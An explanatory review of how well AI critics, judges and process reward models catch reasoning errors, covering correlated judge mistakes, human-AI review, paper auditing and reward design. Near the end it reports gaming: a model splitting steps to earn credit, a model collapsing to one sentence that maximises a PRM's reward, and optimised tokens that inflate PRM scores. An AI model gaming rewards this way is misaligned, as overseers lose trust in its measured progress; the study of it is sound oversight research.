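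A critic from a different company can still share the author's mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the researchers started from a measure called error consistency, which removes that effect. Let c be the share of items that both models get right or both get wrong, and e the share expected if their errors were independent. Then

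k = (c − e) / (1 − e).

Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of items, and their k is 0. If two models always err on the same items, k is 1. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to take the models' probabilities into account. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each model only with others in its group from different developers, and found that similarity rose with accuracy.

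One explanation for the trend is that strong models fail only on the hardest questions, which other models also get wrong. Goel and colleagues doubt this because they found models only slightly more similar on harder questions. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute, since accurate models that agree on the right answer will all be marked wrong if the key is wrong.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge free-text answers by 39 models, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted 71% of the answers by the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). The researchers acknowledge that this is a correlation,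 because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing its abilities.

A critic that solves the problem itself and compares answers accepts a wrong answer only if it reaches the same one. If it fails on 30% of the questions the author got wrong, and its answer matches the author's in 60% of those cases, it misses 18% of the author's wrong answers. If it instead chose at random among three wrong options when it failed, it would miss 10%. Mathematics problems with open answers have many more possible wrong answers, so these percentages may not carry over to them.

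### What an overlap figure means

A more recent result seems to point the other way. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had models judge whether a research report or a coding agent's run met a stated requirement. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding runs. Peng and colleagues conclude that the errors depend more on the judge than on how hard the requirement is to check.

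The 16% and the 60% measure different things. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong and checked whether the wrong answers matched. Two models could rarely fail on the same question but always choose the same wrong option when they do. For accept-or-reject verdicts, this measure would always be 100%, because each chain has only one possible wrong verdict.

A supervisor with two critics needs to know how many flawed chains get past both. Suppose that there are 100 flawed chains and each critic misses 20. If their misses are independent, about 4 chains get past both. Now suppose that half of the chains that got past at least one critic got past both. If x is the number that got past both, then 40 − x got past at least one, and

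x / (40 − x) = 1/2,

so x is 13.3. The second critic cuts the misses from 20 to about 13 instead of 4.

The overlap in this example is 50%, which is the number of chains both critics missed divided by the number at least one missed. Independent critics would still share 4 misses out of 36, an overlap of 11%. This expected overlap depends on how often the critics err, so an overlap figure is hard to interpret without their error rates.

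Peng and colleagues do not define their measure. If it is the same overlap, averaged over the three pairs of models, then given the models' balanced accuracies, independent errors would overlap by about 4% on research reports and 7% on coding runs. The measured overlaps are three to four times as high, so although the models did make different mistakes, they shared far more mistakes than chance would produce.

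Differences in the judges' strictness also lower the overlap figure. On coding runs, GPT-5.4 tended to reject acceptable work by treating optional conditions as requirements, while the other two tended to overlook missing steps. The same item can't produce both a false alarm and a miss, because the work either meets the requirement or doesn't. A strict judge and a lenient one can therefore have a low overlap even if the lenient judge also misses all of the few errors that the strict judge misses. For catching errors, it would be more useful to measure the overlap between misses alone.

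Asking one model repeatedly is the extreme case of using critics that share errors. Peng and colleagues compared single verdicts with majority votes on a sample of the coding runs. With nine votes, five of the six models gained between 0.6 and 4.0 points, but GPT-OSS-120B lost 3.6. It was wrong more often than right on about a fifth of the requirements, and voting made those errors more likely.

### Adding a reviewer from another developer

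*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared a second review by the same model with one by a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten code modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts in Korean, and planted five errors in each. Claude then reviewed them in new sessions, without the conversation that had produced them. GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models also reviewed them. A program matched the reviewers' findings against the 150 planted errors.

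One Claude review found 56 of the 150 errors and one GPT-5.4 review found 64. They had 35 in common, so the pair found 85 (56.7%). Two Claude reviews found 64 (42.7%), a statistically significant difference. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair. On the 29 pieces with complete data, they found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a gain of 4.1 percentage points that was not significant. GPT-5.4 found more errors per review than Claude on average, so much of the mixed pair's lead over two Claude reviews may come from including a better reviewer.

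Switching to a different but weaker reviewer did not help. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 20.0% of the errors per review when it also saw the original request, compared with 27.1% for Claude in a new session. Claude's score in the new session was only 1.5 points higher than when it reviewed its work in the original conversation, and the difference was not significant. This fits Tsui's finding that the self-correction blind spot is small in models trained to reason, although Claude could also see the request in the original conversation.

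The results are weaker evidence than the counts suggest, for several reasons:

- Song worked alone, and the records of Claude's reviews are transcriptions without the raw output. Song excluded one set of 30 reviews because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files.
- Claude's three rounds of review found 56, 37 and 29 errors. The headline comparison uses the round with 56. Depending on the rounds used, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7%, and Claude pairs between 30.0% and 42.7%.
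- The matching program compared keywords with Korean descriptions, but Claude wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in the first round in English. The program may have given it too little credit.
- Claude planted the errors deliberately. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether Claude overlooks mistakes it made without noticing.

Nor do errors in code and tutorials behave like a false step in a proof, where everything after the error may depend on it.

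The counts are still useful for comparing the overlap measures. Claude missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86, including 65 that both missed. Two independent reviewers with the same miss rates would both have missed about 54. The table compares this pair with the example and with Peng and colleagues' judges. All the error-consistency values and the approximate figures are calculated from the published results, using balanced accuracy for the judges.

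| Pair | Each gets wrong | Both get wrong | Both, if independent | Overlap | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example, independent misses | 20% / 20% | 4% | 4% | 11% | 0 |
| Example, half of misses shared | 20% / 20% | 13.3% | 4% | 50% | 0.58 |
| Song, Claude and GPT-5.4 | 63% / 57% | 43% | 36% | 57% | 0.31 |
| Peng and colleagues, research reports | about 7% each | about 2% | about 0.5% | 16% | about 0.2 |
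| Peng and colleagues, coding runs | about 13% each | about 4% | about 2% | 21% | about 0.2 |

Most of the difference between the 57% and 16% overlaps comes from how often the reviewers erred. The results are fairly close once error consistency corrects for that. In both studies, strong models from different developers shared more errors than independent critics would, but far fewer than identical critics would.

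For a single critic, the miss rate on the author's work matters more than the critic's similarity to the author. A closely related critic that misses 10% of the author's errors is better than an unrelated one that misses 30%. Independence matters more when choosing a second critic. Suppose the first critic and a similar second one each miss 10% of flawed chains, and half of the chains missed by either are missed by both. Then 6.7% of flawed chains get past both critics. Replacing the second critic with an independent one that misses 50% would reduce this to 5%. In practice, though, a weak critic will probably miss most of the hard errors that a strong one misses, so their misses are unlikely to be independent.

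A second critic also adds false alarms. Suppose a chain must satisfy both critics, and each wrongly rejects 20% of sound chains. The pair rejects 36% of sound chains if their false alarms are independent, but only 26.7% if half of the sound chains rejected by either critic are rejected by both. Critics that disagree more therefore catch more errors but also reject more sound chains. Some false alarms came from differences in training. Song used keywords to classify false alarms and attributed 9.4% of those from other developers' reviewers to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In most of these, the reviewer claimed that a real tool or feature didn't exist.

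### Checks that do not depend on a model's judgement

Running code can check arithmetic, algebra at chosen values and the output of a program, and the result doesn't depend on how fluently a step is explained. In the cosine chain, a short script would show that the two sides of the equation in step 2 differ, no matter which model wrote the chain or how many other models would have accepted it.

A person or a model still has to turn the step into something a computer can run. If the model that wrote the step also does this, it can repeat its misunderstanding. For example, a model that misreads a programming task may write a wrong program and then a test that expects the wrong result. People can reduce this risk by writing the tests themselves, or by having a different model write them from the original problem without seeing the solution.

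Testing examples can disprove a general claim but rarely prove one. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, so 40 tests in a row would pass. At n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41 and therefore not prime. Many errors, such as a missing case or an unjustified assumption, also don't appear in any equation, so there is nothing to calculate. Only a third of the weak model's failures discussed earlier contained a false equation that a checker could locate.

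Formal proof checkers can catch those errors. In a system such as Lean, the author writes the proof in a formal language, and a small program checks whether each inference follows from the rules. A proof by cases fails if one case is missing, because a goal remains unproved. Such a checker would have rejected both of the incomplete Olympiad proofs that Seed-OSS-36B accepted.

The checker guarantees only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may differ from the problem. For example, Lean's cosine function takes radians. If someone formalizes the cosine problem as cos n = cos 568 without converting from degrees, no whole number from 0 to 180 satisfies it, and the checker would reject even the correct answer, 152. A translation error that makes the statement easy to prove is more dangerous, because the proof then passes even though it establishes nothing about the original problem.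 A person can often check a short statement much faster than a long proof, so it makes sense to have people check the formal statements.

Formal checking also doesn't always locate the first error in the original chain. A model that translates the chain may fix a gap without reporting it, so the formal proof passes while the written argument is still incomplete. When a formal proof fails, the translation may be wrong, or a correct step may need more detail than the author gave. ProofGrid avoids this problem because its models write in a formal language from the start. Most reasoning that people want to check isn't written that way, and the reasoning behind a medical diagnosis or a web search may have no agreed set of rules it can be translated into.

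## Errors that human reviewers miss and critics catch, and the reverse

A person can also act as the second critic. People learn to reason very differently from language models, so their mistakes might be more independent of the first critic's. This is hard to test because most test sets, including ProcessBench, treat experts' labels as the truth. If a model reports a real error that the experts overlooked, the test counts it as a false alarm. A fair comparison needs errors known from some other source. Most researchers have planted the errors themselves or collected mistakes that authors later admitted.

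### People working with a critic

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a large OpenAI model to criticize short summaries of a passage. Labelers wrote down every flaw they could find in a summary. Those who also saw up to eight critiques from the model found about 50% more flaws than those who worked alone, and took only slightly longer.

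Some of the extra flaws might not have been real, so the researchers also had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Labelers found the intended flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. The people who wrote these summaries judged about the same share of criticisms valid in both cases, 73% without help and 71% with it. But labelers wrote more criticisms with help. Valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and invalid ones, calculated from those percentages, rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

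Most of the gain came from minor flaws and omissions in the summary, although labelers also found more serious errors. In a separate comparison, people rated the model's critiques as helpful less often than human-written ones. A critic can evidently help a reviewer even if it is the weaker of the two. However, *FindTheFlaws* (2025) points out that the task was fairly easy because a labeler could check each criticism against the passage without special expertise.

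In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) turned to computer code with CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model trained on people's ratings of its critiques. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one, so the researchers knew where each bug was. They asked the contractors to choose bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts.

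Other contractors then reviewed the code without help. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on a typical review. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

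In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a directory called /safedir. Its code checked whether the file's path started with "/safedir". CriticGPT pointed out that paths in a similarly named directory, such as /safedir2, would also pass. The check looks right to a reader who is thinking only of the intended directory. In the same review, CriticGPT exaggerated the importance of several harmless details.

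Contractors also compared critiques of bugs that ChatGPT had made naturally and a person had already caught, and they preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one in 63% of comparisons. This set leaves out any bug that people always miss, so the result probably understates what a critic adds. But CriticGPT also reported nonexistent and trivial problems far more often than people did.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's review wrote more comprehensive critiques than those who worked alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. They also invented fewer problems than CriticGPT did. They often deleted its comments but seldom added their own, so they mainly filtered out false alarms, which is easier when a critique gives the location of each supposed error.

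### Answers that a person had rated flawless

McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that one person had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless.

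The 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of the "flawless" data was flawed. The second reviewers may also have been too ready to accept a criticism once they had read it. The experiment couldn't rule this out because it had no independent record of which answers were wrong.

In one experiment, contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed a set of tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running any code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly improve their choices. The researchers had needed many samples from ChatGPT to find correct solutions to problems this hard, but gave the critic only one attempt at each review. They suspect this mismatch explains the failure, but did not test whether a critic with more computation would have helped.

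### The same chains for people and models

Park and colleagues gave the chains from their moral-judgement study to the 800 participants and to six models that can read images. The researchers planted omissions (missing premises or inferences), contradictions and hallucinations (details found in neither the image nor the text) in some chains and left others clean.

| Planted error | People who reported an error | Range over six models |
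|---|---|---|
| Omission | 39.4% | 30–68% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 70–94% |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 50–88% |

People also reported an error in 15.5% of the clean chains, so their detection rate for omissions was only 24 percentage points above their false alarm rate, compared with 54 for contradictions.

A missing step is hard to notice because the reader has to work out what the argument needs and then see that part of it is absent. A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and an invented detail by looking at the picture. People also often fill in obvious premises without thinking, so some of the omissions may have seemed too obvious to count as errors, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-OSS-120B similarly supplied the missing justification in an incomplete proof and then accepted the proof.

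Asking the models the same question several times did not help much. In five separate calls for each chain, they identified contradictions every time but omissions in only 28.4% of calls. For 58% of the omissions, all five calls missed the error.

Changing the prompt helped much more. With a generic prompt, models detected 31% of omissions. A prompt that described the types of error raised this to 79%, and the false alarm rate on clean chains was 20% with both prompts. A prompt that asked specifically about omissions reached 90% but raised false alarms on half of the clean chains. Subtracting the false alarm rate from the detection rate gives margins of 11, 59 and 40 points. By this measure, people did better than models given the generic prompt (24 points against 11) but much worse than models given the list of error types. People did not get the list, which might have helped them too. Park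 and colleagues' paper is also inconsistent about which of the first two prompts produced the ranges in the table, so small differences between people and models there mean little.

Participants reported errors in 50.4% of chains with hedging words such as "might" and "perhaps", and in 40.5% of those with words such as "definitely" and "obvious". Participants who missed an error rated their trust in the system at 3.12 on a seven-point scale, close to the 3.23 from those who had read a chain without errors, while those who reported an error rated it at 1.99. In 27.5% of the trials with an omission, the participant missed it and also agreed with the verdict or trusted the system, about twice the rate for the other two types of error.

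The percentages probably don't carry over to experts reading proofs. The participants were crowd workers, and a moral argument has no agreed list of premises it must state. The researchers also didn't ask participants where the error was, so someone who objected to a sound sentence got credit for finding the planted error.

### Errors that had already passed review

Expert reviewers also miss serious errors. *FLAWS* (2025) cites controlled studies in which reviewers overlooked major errors in papers and recommended acceptance. Mistakes in finished papers are therefore a natural way to test whether critics add anything to expert review.

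Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, collected 83 papers from 2024 onwards with 91 errors that their authors had admitted. The SPOT set includes withdrawn preprints that may never have had a formal review, but every error had at least got past the authors. Of the errors, 37 are in equations or proofs, 27 are duplicated or manipulated images, and most of the rest are numbers that don't match. Each model read a whole paper at a time, about 13,000 tokens on average, and listed the errors it found with their locations.

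OpenAI's o3, the best of the ten models, found 21.1% of the errors, and 6.1% of its flags matched a known error. That is about 19 errors found and 300 other flags, or three to four other flags per paper. Some of those flags could have been real errors missing from the list, so experts checked the flags on a few of the papers. They found only one such error, a surface area given in square centimeters instead of square meters.

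Newer systems find far more errors. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on the 29 equation and proof errors in SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16, while the Paper Assistant Tool, which runs on the same model, found 26. The tool divides a paper into sections by theme, uses more computation on the harder ones, has a separate agent check each section with the whole paper as context, and merges the reports.

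In one paper about Banach spaces, the single call accepted a false claim, while the tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem. No reviewer could have found the error by checking the text for consistency.

Jayaram and colleagues compare their 89.7% with o3's 21.1%, but o3's figure covers all of SPOT, including the image errors, none of which it found. On equation and proof errors alone, o3 found 62.6% in at least one of four runs. Jayaram and colleagues also used a more lenient grader, which accepted any logically equivalent description of the error. The improvement is real but smaller than the gap between 89.7% and 21.1%. The paper does not report what share of the tool's flags were correct, so it is unclear how much work a reader would have to do to find the 26 real errors among them.

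An earlier version of the tool reviewed more than 4,700 submissions to two computer science conferences before the deadline, and 857 authors answered a survey. Among respondents, 11.6% at the theory conference STOC and 35.4% at the machine learning conference ICML said it had found an error in their theoretical results that took more than an hour to fix. But only 55.8% at STOC and 64.8% at ICML described its feedback as mostly or entirely grounded in fact, and false claims that a proof was wrong were among the most common complaints. The authors who replied may also have been more satisfied than those who didn't. An author can often dismiss a false claim about their own proof quickly, but an outside reviewer would need longer.

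Other studies measure how often critics' flags are correct. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a checker for published AI papers in which one model lists mistakes and a second removes those it classifies as false. Experts confirmed 263 of the checker's 316 flags in 60 papers. The flags ranged from invalid proofs to wrong cross-references, so the 263 include errors that would not trouble most readers. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two of the paper's authors reviewed 29 AI-written proofs that a Claude Opus model had marked as wrong, and agreed that 26 were wrong.

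*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI review systems on 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93.

| Study | Errors or papers | Known errors found | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues, o3 | 91 errors that authors admitted | 21.1% | 6.1% |
| Jayaram and colleagues, Paper Assistant Tool | 29 of those errors, in equations and proofs | 89.7% | Not reported |
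| Litvak, best single system | 100 planted errors | 71% | Not measured |
| *To Err Is Human* | 60 published AI papers | Unknown | 83% |
| *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* | 29 rejected proofs | Unknown | 90% |

Only the oldest study gives both figures. Combining the 89.7% from one recent system with the 83% from another would be a mistake, because a checker can usually raise either figure by lowering the other. None of these experiments had a new group of human reviewers check the same papers. Critics found some errors that earlier readers missed, but a second careful reader might have found many of them too, since people had found every error in SPOT by the time Son and colleagues collected it.

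### Contradictions and slips

Critics seem to help most when the evidence for an error is in the text but spread across a long document. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists compared AI and human reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. One noted that only GPT-5.2 had questioned a paper whose abstract claimed "no passivation" for a device while a figure caption described a protective coating. Another credited Claude with spotting misordered numbers that had produced a physiologically impossible heart rate. These are individual comments, not rates, but they are consistent with Park and colleagues' result that models are good at finding contradictions.

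Critics can also report contradictions that don't exist. One SPOT paper gave the best concentration of an acid as 0.006 to 0.016 M (moles per liter), but its recipes used 0.2 M, and o3 reported this as an inconsistency. The first figure was the concentration in the final mixture and the second was the concentration before mixing, but the paper didn't say so. A chemist would probably have worked this out from the recipes.

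### Missing steps, cases and assumptions

The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's experiment were all omissions, which he had created by deleting information from a paper. Pandit and colleagues' annotators objected to similar gaps in the two Olympiad proofs that Seed-OSS-36B accepted.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's two expressions were equal at a single point, so their coefficients didn't have to match. For example, x² and x are equal at x = 1, but they are different polynomials. Claude Sonnet 4's proof had to cover every number that is not an even integer, but it covered only those equal to an odd integer plus a fraction of at least 2/3, leaving out many numbers, such as 2.1. The annotators also complained that this proof cited a theorem without showing exactly how it applied.

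The annotators had the official solutions and several rounds of review, while the critic had neither. Pandit and colleagues also treated the annotators' labels as correct, so their case study could not have revealed an error that the annotators missed.

Omissions are easier to find when the reviewer has something to compare the text with. The critic in Saunders and colleagues' experiment could read the passage, and its most common criticism was that the summary had left something out. Formal statements can also make omissions easier to find, because they have to list every assumption a theorem needs. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), mathematicians translated 50 published theorems into a formal language and reviewed the translations by hand. They then ran three audits with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In seven cases, the audits found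 that the published theorem was false as stated because an assumption was missing. Most of the missing assumptions were trivial, but the papers had passed review at a leading mathematics journal.

The same audits found mistakes in the translations of 11 other theorems, more than a fifth of the set. Human review of the formal statement, the natural safeguard when a computer checks the proof, is therefore not enough by itself, and a critic can usefully check the statement too.

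Comparing a proof with a reference solution can also mislead a critic. The three sound proofs that Claude Opus wrongly rejected all omitted a case that appears in a longer human proof. The model treated the omission as a gap, but the experts found that the shorter proofs were correct without that case. A reference solution may include more than a proof needs, so a critic has to judge whether an omitted part is necessary.

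### Flaws in the central argument

The evidence conflicts most on errors deep inside a specialized argument. One mathematics paper in SPOT was withdrawn because of a gap in the proofs of two main theorems. Both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged problems only in section 3, the one part that the gap did not affect, and the expert who checked these objections found them false. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) reports similar failures. The models at first endorsed incorrect economics proofs and defended them with plausible but unfounded arguments, and they did not conclude by themselves that a result was wrong.

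Developers of more elaborate systems report better results with research mathematics. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, a refereeing system that uses leading models. In each of eleven OpenAI preprints, it reportedly found a nontrivial mistake that OpenAI's own review had missed and that experts confirmed. In another manuscript, OSVerify found a major error in a proof, and GPT-6 Pro repaired it. Three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found nothing wrong with the repaired proof, but OSVerify found a second error that invalidated it. The account doesn't include how many of OSVerify's objections were wrong.

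The main conclusions of the eleven preprints survived correction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 assessments of ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026 and found no confirmed substantive error remaining in a main result. The two findings are compatible because a proof can contain a real but fixable mistake. Some of the assessments were more thorough than others, so an undiscovered error remains possible.

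Someone still has to decide whether a mistake threatens the result. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that models tend to confuse important errors with harmless typos, partly because both may involve only a couple of symbols. CriticGPT likewise exaggerated minor problems in code that contained a real security hole.

In the economics study, people and models divided the work in the opposite way from CriticGPT's teams. A person suspected where the flaw was, and the models then followed the argument and did the algebra, in one case completing a proof after someone had supplied the key idea. Locating the error this way takes the kind of expertise that a critic is supposed to make less necessary. However, the study relied on one researcher's conversations with a few models, and the Paper Assistant Tool's counterexample shows that a system with more computation can sometimes find such a flaw without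 a hint.

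## Using a critic's verdicts to choose answers and train models

The errors a critic misses matter more when someone uses its verdicts to choose answers or train models. Suppose an author model solves a hard problem in 10 of 100 attempts, and a critic accepts 90% of sound chains and 10% of flawed ones. It then accepts 9 sound chains and 9 flawed ones, so half of the accepted chains are wrong. If the model solved the problem in 50 attempts, only 5 of the 50 accepted chains would be wrong. Training adds another difficulty, because the author model can learn to write the kind of flawed chain that the critic accepts.

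### Combining step scores

A PRM scores each step, but best-of-N selection needs one number per solution. The usual rules take the lowest step score, the product of the scores, or the score of the last step. They can each pick a different solution:

| Solution | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 for each of six steps | **0.90** | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.95, 0.80 | 0.80 | **0.76** | 0.80 |
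| C | 0.98, 0.98, 0.40, 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.37 | **0.97** |

The product treats the scores as probabilities, so small doubts add up and long solutions score lower. The minimum depends only on the weakest step, regardless of length. The last-step rule leaves out the 0.40 in solution C. That makes sense if the scores estimate the chance of reaching the right answer, since the model that wrote the solution may have recovered after that step. If the scores measure whether each step is correct, C probably contains an error.

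The best rule therefore depends on the PRM's training labels. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that the last-step rule worked poorly for PRMs trained on human labels but much better for those trained on Monte Carlo labels. The minimum generally worked well for best-of-N. Jia and colleagues use the product for PRMs that output probabilities and the minimum for those that output other kinds of score, while *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses the last step. *Grounding the Score* (2026) compared five rules on problems with images, including one based on the position of the first error. The geometric mean, the product adjusted for length, was best or close to it. It would choose A in the table above.

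Another option is a weighted vote, which adds up the scores of the solutions that give each answer and picks the answer with the highest total. Suppose three solutions to the cosine problem give 152 and each have a minimum score of 0.5, and one gives 28 and has a minimum score of 0.9. Best-of-N picks 28, but the weighted vote picks 152, by 1.5 to 0.9. In *SCAN* (2025), voting did better than taking the solution with the highest minimum score. Voting needs short answers that a program can match, so it can't choose between proofs.

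Using extra computation to check solutions can also improve results more than using it to generate more solutions. In *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators*, prompted reasoning models choosing among 8 solutions beat standard reward models choosing among 64 by 4.3 to 6.6%, with the same total computation. The reasoning models judged each step and the whole solution, and the two judgements counted equally.

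Selecting solutions by PRM score can exploit the PRM's mistakes even without training. In a guided search, the PRM's scores determine which partial solutions the author model continues, and *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) shows flawed steps surviving because they scored well. Considering more candidates gives the search more chances to find a flawed step that the PRM scores highly.

### Process and outcome feedback in 2022

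In reinforcement learning, a model writes solutions, a reward scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Uesato and colleagues ran the first thorough comparison of rewarding steps and rewarding answers, using a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. They sampled 96 candidate solutions at a time and trained the model on those that passed a filter, which was either the answer key, an outcome reward model or a PRM. The PRM learned from human labels on 1,560 solutions.

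The researchers measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step. Some models started from human-written solutions and others from five worked examples in a prompt. After training, a reward model helped choose the final solution.

| Starting point | Filter during training | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
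| Five examples | Answer key | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Five examples | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions | None | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Answer key | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training with only the answer key produced fairly good answers, but a model that had never learned from human solutions also learned a good deal of bad reasoning. The results in the last three rows are too close to tell apart. The annotators often disagreed, and the 12.4% would be 2.1% if both had to object and 22.8% if one objection were enough.

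The outcome reward model did as well as the PRM, and its scores agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to GSM8K. A wrong step rarely leads to the right number on grade-school problems, so the two kinds of label are nearly the same there, but not on Olympiad problems.

### Turning the first error into a reward

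Current outcome-based training usually samples a group of solutions to each problem, scores each one 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, then subtracts the group's average score. Every token in a solution gets the same credit, so if a solution goes wrong in its eighth step, training discourages the seven correct steps as much as the mistake. If the whole group fails, the model learns nothing from that problem.

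Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, use a PRM only to locate the first error in solutions with wrong answers. Of 3,000 such solutions, 88% had at least one correct step before the error, and on average the correct opening made up 34% of the steps. Their method, VPPO, gives tokens before the error a credit of 0.5 and tokens from the error onwards 0, while solutions with right answers still get 1.

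Take four solutions, and suppose that each wrong one earns credit for the first half of its tokens. Subtracting the group's average gives these values (the outcome rows leave out a scaling step that the standard method adds):

| Group and method | Right solution | Wrong solutions, first half | Wrong solutions, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right, outcome only | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| One right, VPPO | +0.56 | +0.06 | −0.44 |
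| None right, outcome only | – | 0 | 0 |
| None right, VPPO | – | +0.25 | −0.25 |

With VPPO, the model can learn even from a group in which every solution is wrong. If several solutions in a group are right, the average can exceed 0.5, which makes the credit for correct steps negative. For the strongest model, Liu and colleagues therefore raised any negative credit for these steps to zero.

Three Qwen3 models were trained on competition problems and tested on eight sets of mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B located the errors. The other two methods also use step-level information, but they combine it into one reward for the whole solution.

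| Average accuracy | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 33.7% | 36.6% | 42.9% |
| Outcome plus average step score | 31.8% | 35.2% | 39.8% |
| Outcome plus share of correct steps | 32.4% | 35.0% | 43.1% |
| VPPO | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.8% |

VPPO gained between 1.4 and 1.9 points over outcome-only training, while adding the average step score to the reward made every model worse. So the same PRM can help or hurt training depending on how its scores are used. VPPO's gains varied across the eight tests, which checked only final answers. VPPO also gives full credit to a correct answer even when a step is wrong, so it doesn't address the problem that Uesato and colleagues measured.

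In the first version of the method, the model had to label its steps "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and it received credit for everything before the first wrong step. It learned to split a large step containing an error into many small ones, so that most of the text counted as correct. Liu and colleagues reduced this behavior by withholding credit from the last part of the text before the first wrong step. The withheld part is as long as the problem statement, so small steps added just before the error receive no credit.

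### How models learn to exploit a PRM

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition, using a PRM's score as the only reward. With Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to answer every problem with the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

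The experiment shows that a rising PRM score is not evidence of better reasoning. However, the AIME is so hard for a model this small that accuracy had little room to fall, and a more capable model might have learned something useful before it found the exploit.

To measure how much of the gain in Skywork PRM scores came from wording, the researchers had the trained model solve new problems, then reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after it, and 0.472 after rewording, so about 43% of the gain came from phrasing. The other 57% doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning, since it may come from content that looks advanced but is wrong. Rewording ordinary solutions had barely changed the scores from a larger Skywork PRM, so a PRM's sensitivity to style may not show up until a model is trained against it.

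Tiwari and colleagues also searched directly for text that raises the score. Adding 100 optimized tokens to flawed solutions raised the small Skywork PRM's average score from 0.305 to 0.924 on problems not used in the search. The tokens were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". The same attack failed on Qwen's PRM, but that model had a different weakness, as deleting the question lowered its score by only 0.07 on average. Each attack used only eight solutions for the search and eight for the test.

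### Scoring by the worst step

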